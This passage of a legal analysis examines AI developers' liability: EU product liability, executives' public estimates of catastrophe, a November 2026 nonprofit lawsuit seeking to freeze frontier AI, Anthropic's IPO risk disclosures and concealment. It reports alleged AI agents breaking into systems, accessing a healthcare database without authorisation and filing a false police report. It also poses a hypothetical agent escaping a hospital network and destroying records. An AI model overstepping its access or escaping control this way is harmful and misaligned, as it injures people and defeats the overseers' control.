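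Avoiding tests would not help a developer use the defence, because it depends on what anyone could have found. Member states may exclude the defence, either by keeping an existing rule or by introducing one, in the public interest, for particular kinds of product.

### A red-team finding that stayed secret

In this invented example, a developer's red team finds in January 2027 that a new chatbot sometimes tells people to stop taking prescribed medicine if they complain about side effects for long enough. The company releases the chatbot in February without fixing the problem or adding a warning. In May, Marta, who has epilepsy and lives in a country that has adopted the directive, stops taking her medicine on the chatbot's advice. Two days later she has a seizure and breaks her shoulder.

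Marta has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. Medical records prove the injury. Her saved conversation should make the claim plausible enough for a disclosure order, even though she has never heard of the red-team report. A request for every safety test the company ran might be disproportionate, so she would do better to ask only for tests of advice about stopping medicine.

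If the company discloses the report, she can use it to show that the advice was a recurring fault, and the company can't plausibly say that the fault was undiscoverable. She does not need to find out which managers read it. If the company withholds the report, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. But somebody has to notice that a document is missing, perhaps because a former employee reveals it or another document refers to it. Under the Code, the developer must keep a detailed description of certain evaluations for at least ten years after releasing a model, which makes it harder to say that no record exists. However, those evaluations concern systemic risks and might not include this one.

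To have the court presume causation, Marta would argue that a seizure is a typical result of suddenly stopping epilepsy treatment. The company's withholding of the report would not be enough to create that presumption. The company could rebut it with evidence that she had already stopped treatment a week before she asked for advice. Because her complaint is about the advice itself, she would not have to prove that she would have obeyed a warning, as she might have to in California. A family suing over a suicide would find causation harder to prove.

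The directive provides compensation for her losses but not punitive damages, so a company that hid the fault could owe her the same amount as one that missed it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

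The AI Act does not compensate victims, and the new product liability rules exclude some important ones. Only natural persons can claim for their own losses, so Hugging Face could not have used the rules to recover the cost of the break-in. A maker is also not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could exclude a model that does damage during a test before release. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Until one exists, a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on ordinary national law and would usually have to prove that the developer was at fault.

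## Risks of catastrophe that developers announce themselves

Heads of AI companies have volunteered that their technology might end in disaster, and some have estimated the probability, whereas tobacco companies spent more than forty years denying that cigarettes caused disease. Four nonprofit groups collected the AI executives' remarks in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which they filed against five developers on 12 November 2026.

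| Speaker | Statement | Weakness as evidence against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In 2015, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | OpenAI did not exist yet, and he may have been half joking |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | In 2014, that developing AI was like "summoning the demon"; later, that it could cause "civilization destruction" | He was talking about AI in general |
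| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | In 2025, that there was about a 25 per cent chance of the future of AI going "really, really badly" | The figure covers the whole industry, and "badly" could mean many things |
| Google DeepMind | In a 2025 paper, that human-level AI might arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" | It describes a possible harm without saying how likely it is |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | That superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including whether people keep control of it | It is too vague to show much |

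### Is a prediction a warning?

A useful warning identifies a danger and lets people do something about it. Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe does neither for someone using a chatbot. Adam Raine's parents could not have learned from it that safeguards can weaken in a long conversation, so it could not fulfil a developer's duty to warn them.

Some announcements are more practical. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned in a letter that there was a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI, and asked for help to protect hospitals and water systems. A hospital that receives this warning can update its software and keep offline copies of its records. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accuses the companies of fighting to weaken or block safeguards at the same time. A warning can be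 true even if the companies that gave it lobby against a law, but the lobbying might make a jury doubt that they took the warning seriously.

Predictions are better evidence that a company could foresee a danger. In September 2026, Amodei warned that in six to twelve months AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). If an Anthropic model did something like that in 2027, the company could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen it.

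But a developer can foresee a kind of disaster without knowing that a particular model will cause one. The heater company's laboratory counted four failures in 200 tests, while Amodei's figure is a personal judgement about an event that has never happened. A developer would argue that such a risk is "merely speculative or conjectural", a category which California excludes from strict liability for failure to warn. Jurors in a negligence case could still weigh the risk, because they consider how bad a harm would be as well as how likely.

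That weighing produces strange results when the harm is large enough. Suppose one company's work adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8 million deaths on average, and the burden of almost any precaution looks small by comparison. A judge would want to know how the tenth of a point was estimated, and nobody has a good answer.

The company would also argue that its rivals would carry on if it stopped, perhaps less carefully, so its work adds nothing to the danger or even reduces it. Every developer can make this argument, and it may be true of one, but it can't be true of all of them at once. The *Borel* court faced a similar difficulty over asbestos dust and let the jury treat every manufacturer as a cause, but Clarence Borel was already ill when he sued, whereas the catastrophe that AI developers describe has not happened.

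### Why a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

Under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third), a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so when a warning would leave a significant part of that danger in place. If the heater company could have fitted a reliable switch for a few pence, it generally could not leave the bad switch in and print a warning instead. The drafters reasoned that warnings do not reach everyone, and that people who read them may be inattentive or have little motive to obey.

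The Second Restatement was more favorable to sellers. Under its comment j, a product was not defective if it was safe when the user followed the warning. The drafters of the Third Restatement rejected that position, and a developer that used its chief executive's public warnings as a defense would in effect be asking a court to restore it.

Comment l helps a claimant only if a safer design exists. The nonprofits allege that nobody can reliably control these models. That allegation could help the developers, because a company cannot be blamed for omitting a safeguard that nobody has invented. The claimant could answer that cruder precautions exist, such as cutting a model off from the internet or not releasing it. She would have an easier case in California. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's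 benefits outweigh its risks.

A warning also matters because it gives people a choice. Borel could have changed trades, and Glynn Davis could have refused the vaccine. The nonprofits allege that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The patients and the police had not chosen to use those agents and had no practical way to avoid them, so even a public warning would have helped them little. For the same reason, a developer could not easily argue that the injured person knew the danger and accepted it, the defence that worked against Rose Cipollone.

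### The suit of 12 November 2026

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general.

They write that the companies "have been frank" about the danger, and use that frankness as evidence that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended and that "there is no reliable method to control" them. They also cite events from 2026, beginning with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which they say OpenAI did not discover until days later.

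*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes a 63-page complaint under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint relies on the bans on unlawful and unfair practices. The ban on fraudulent practices fits the allegations badly because it is suited to cases where a company misled its customers.

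The unlawful part lets a claimant borrow almost any other law and treat a breach of it as unfair competition. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
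- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. In California, a nuisance includes anything that is harmful to health or interferes with people's free use of their property. The nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

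The Unfair Competition Law suits people who fear a disaster that has not happened, because it does not require anyone to have been hurt or to prove that a company meant harm, and it lets a court stop a practice that a business only proposes to begin. A private person who sues directly over a public nuisance must normally show that it caused her a kind of harm that the general public did not suffer. The nonprofits can try to avoid that requirement by using nuisance as the basis for a claim under the statute. They may still need the executives' remarks to prove that the companies knew of the danger, because the appeal court in the lead paint case required actual knowledge. The cities and counties in that case had to look for evidence of such knowledge in century-old trade magazines.

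The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from independently carrying out or directing research into more capable systems.

A judge would struggle to define "more capable", because a new model might write better software but worse German, and one that follows its instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. If the order limited each company to the level of its own best system, it would also prevent the weaker companies from catching up. Companies outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could continue as before.

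As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment. OpenAI's reaction to an earlier request may suggest part of its defence. In September, Florida asked the judge in its own case to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and wanted rules for "the entire AI industry – not just one company" (Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026)). The pause makes an order look less urgent, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to say that stopping is impossible.

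### Standing, future harm and policy

The nonprofits first need standing, the right to bring the case. Under this law, they have it only if they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the risks of AI.

That may be enough in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group complained that an insurer was discouraging referrals outside its network. The group's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. The California Supreme Court held that staff time spent this way can count as lost money or property, provided the organisation was defending its existing mission and not simply preparing a lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more difficulty, because it would presumably have spent the money on AI risks anyway. One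 plaintiff with standing would generally be enough to keep the case going.

Governments do not face this obstacle, because the statute lets California's attorney general sue without having lost anything. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October are also asking, under their own laws, for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

The second difficulty is that the catastrophe has not happened yet. Courts will stop a threatened injury, but they want evidence that it is a realistic prospect, and a chief executive's guess is weak evidence for halting a line of research. The break-ins are much stronger evidence because they did happen, but they justify a narrower remedy. Proof of repeated break-ins would readily support an order not to run agents without proper containment if they can reach outside systems, but it would not support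 a ban on every more capable model.

Before the nonprofits sued, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent an AI disaster. Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits have persuasive evidence of safety problems but will find it considerably harder to justify the court order they want. He objects that they treat incomplete understanding as a lack of control, and points out that people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty. The comparison only partly supports the companies, because regulators must approve an airliner or a new drug before anyone sells it, and American law has no such step for AI models.

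The third difficulty is that courts are reluctant to set policy. California judges may decline to hear an unfair competition claim that would make them decide complicated economic questions or do a regulator's job. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeal court refused for that reason to judge how a health insurer shared financial risk with doctors. Deciding how fast five companies may develop AI is a bigger question. The legislature has also already passed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to manage and disclose catastrophic risks but doesn't forbid them to build anything. The nonprofits can correctly answer that a law does not permit everything it fails to ban, but few judges are likely to impose the freeze on that basis.

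### What investors must be told

Investors have a clearer right than users to be told about a company's dangers. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission describing the material factors that make the investment risky. If the statement misstates an important fact, or omits one that the rules require, people who bought the shares can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, does require intent or something close to it, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that it covers half-truths but not pure silence.

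A description of a risk can be a half-truth if the company says something might happen when it already has. In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its lawyers and policy staff warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the shareholders' claims over those reports go ahead, because warning only of future risks can mislead investors when one of those risks has already materialised. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

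The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it allegedly knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Judge Bumatay, dissenting in part, thought the warning was about damage to Facebook's business, and that no such damage was known yet. The majority held that the warning could mislead even if that damage came later. The U.S. Supreme Court heard argument but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it, so the ruling still binds federal courts in California.

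### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they run to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. One risk factor is that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

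A registration statement is more useful to a claimant than an interview as evidence of what a developer knew, because lawyers check it line by line and the chief executive and directors sign it. Anthropic also told investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). This is fair for shareholders to know, but after an accident a claimant would read the same sentence to a jury as proof that the company had weighed the competitive harm of testing.

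One passage in Anthropic's filing raises the question in the Alphabet case, because investors could complain if a company described something that had already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic wrote that increasingly autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its own models had already broken into four organisations' systems, though not on a scale that most people would call catastrophic. But Anthropic had announced the break-ins months earlier, and a court would read the passage alongside the rest of the filing and what investors already knew. The claim would be far stronger against a company that had kept such incidents secret.

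Anthropic also warned that a catastrophe could cost more than insurers can cover. Sellers (2026) adds in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company has promised some business partners unlimited compensation for certain losses, and that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Liability encourages care only up to the amount a company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage. Its shareholders can lose only what they invested, so other people bear nine-tenths of the harm, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives the company too little reason to prevent it. Governments often address this problem by requiring insurance, as they do for drivers, but that does not work if no insurer will write the policy.

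### What would amount to concealment

Developers have been most open about the largest and vaguest dangers. They are known to have withheld more specific information, such as the examples of weak monitoring that METR read in Anthropic's internal report and the two episodes that OpenAI did not formally report to the EU's AI Office.

Neither omission is fraud by itself. Declining to publish a probability of disaster is not fraud by itself either, because a developer may have no estimate to disclose.

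The legal position changes when a specific finding contradicts what a company has told people who rely on that statement. Suppose a developer assures a hospital that its agent cannot leave the hospital's network, while its engineers have a log of the agent escaping from a network elsewhere. If managers knowingly withheld the log so that the hospital would sign, and the agent then escaped and destroyed patients' records, the hospital would have a good claim for concealment. The developer could not defend itself by pointing to an interview in which its chief executive put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 25 per cent, because the hospital wanted to know about the specific agent it was buying.

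An estimate can also be dishonest. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case under section 11, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for stating an opinion it does not sincerely hold, or for leaving out facts when the omission misleads investors about the opinion's basis. If a chief executive told investors that the chance of disaster was 5 per cent when he privately believed it was 40, he would have misstated his opinion, however uncertain both numbers were. Internal messages, like those that tobacco companies tried for decades to keep out of court, would probably be needed to prove what he believed.
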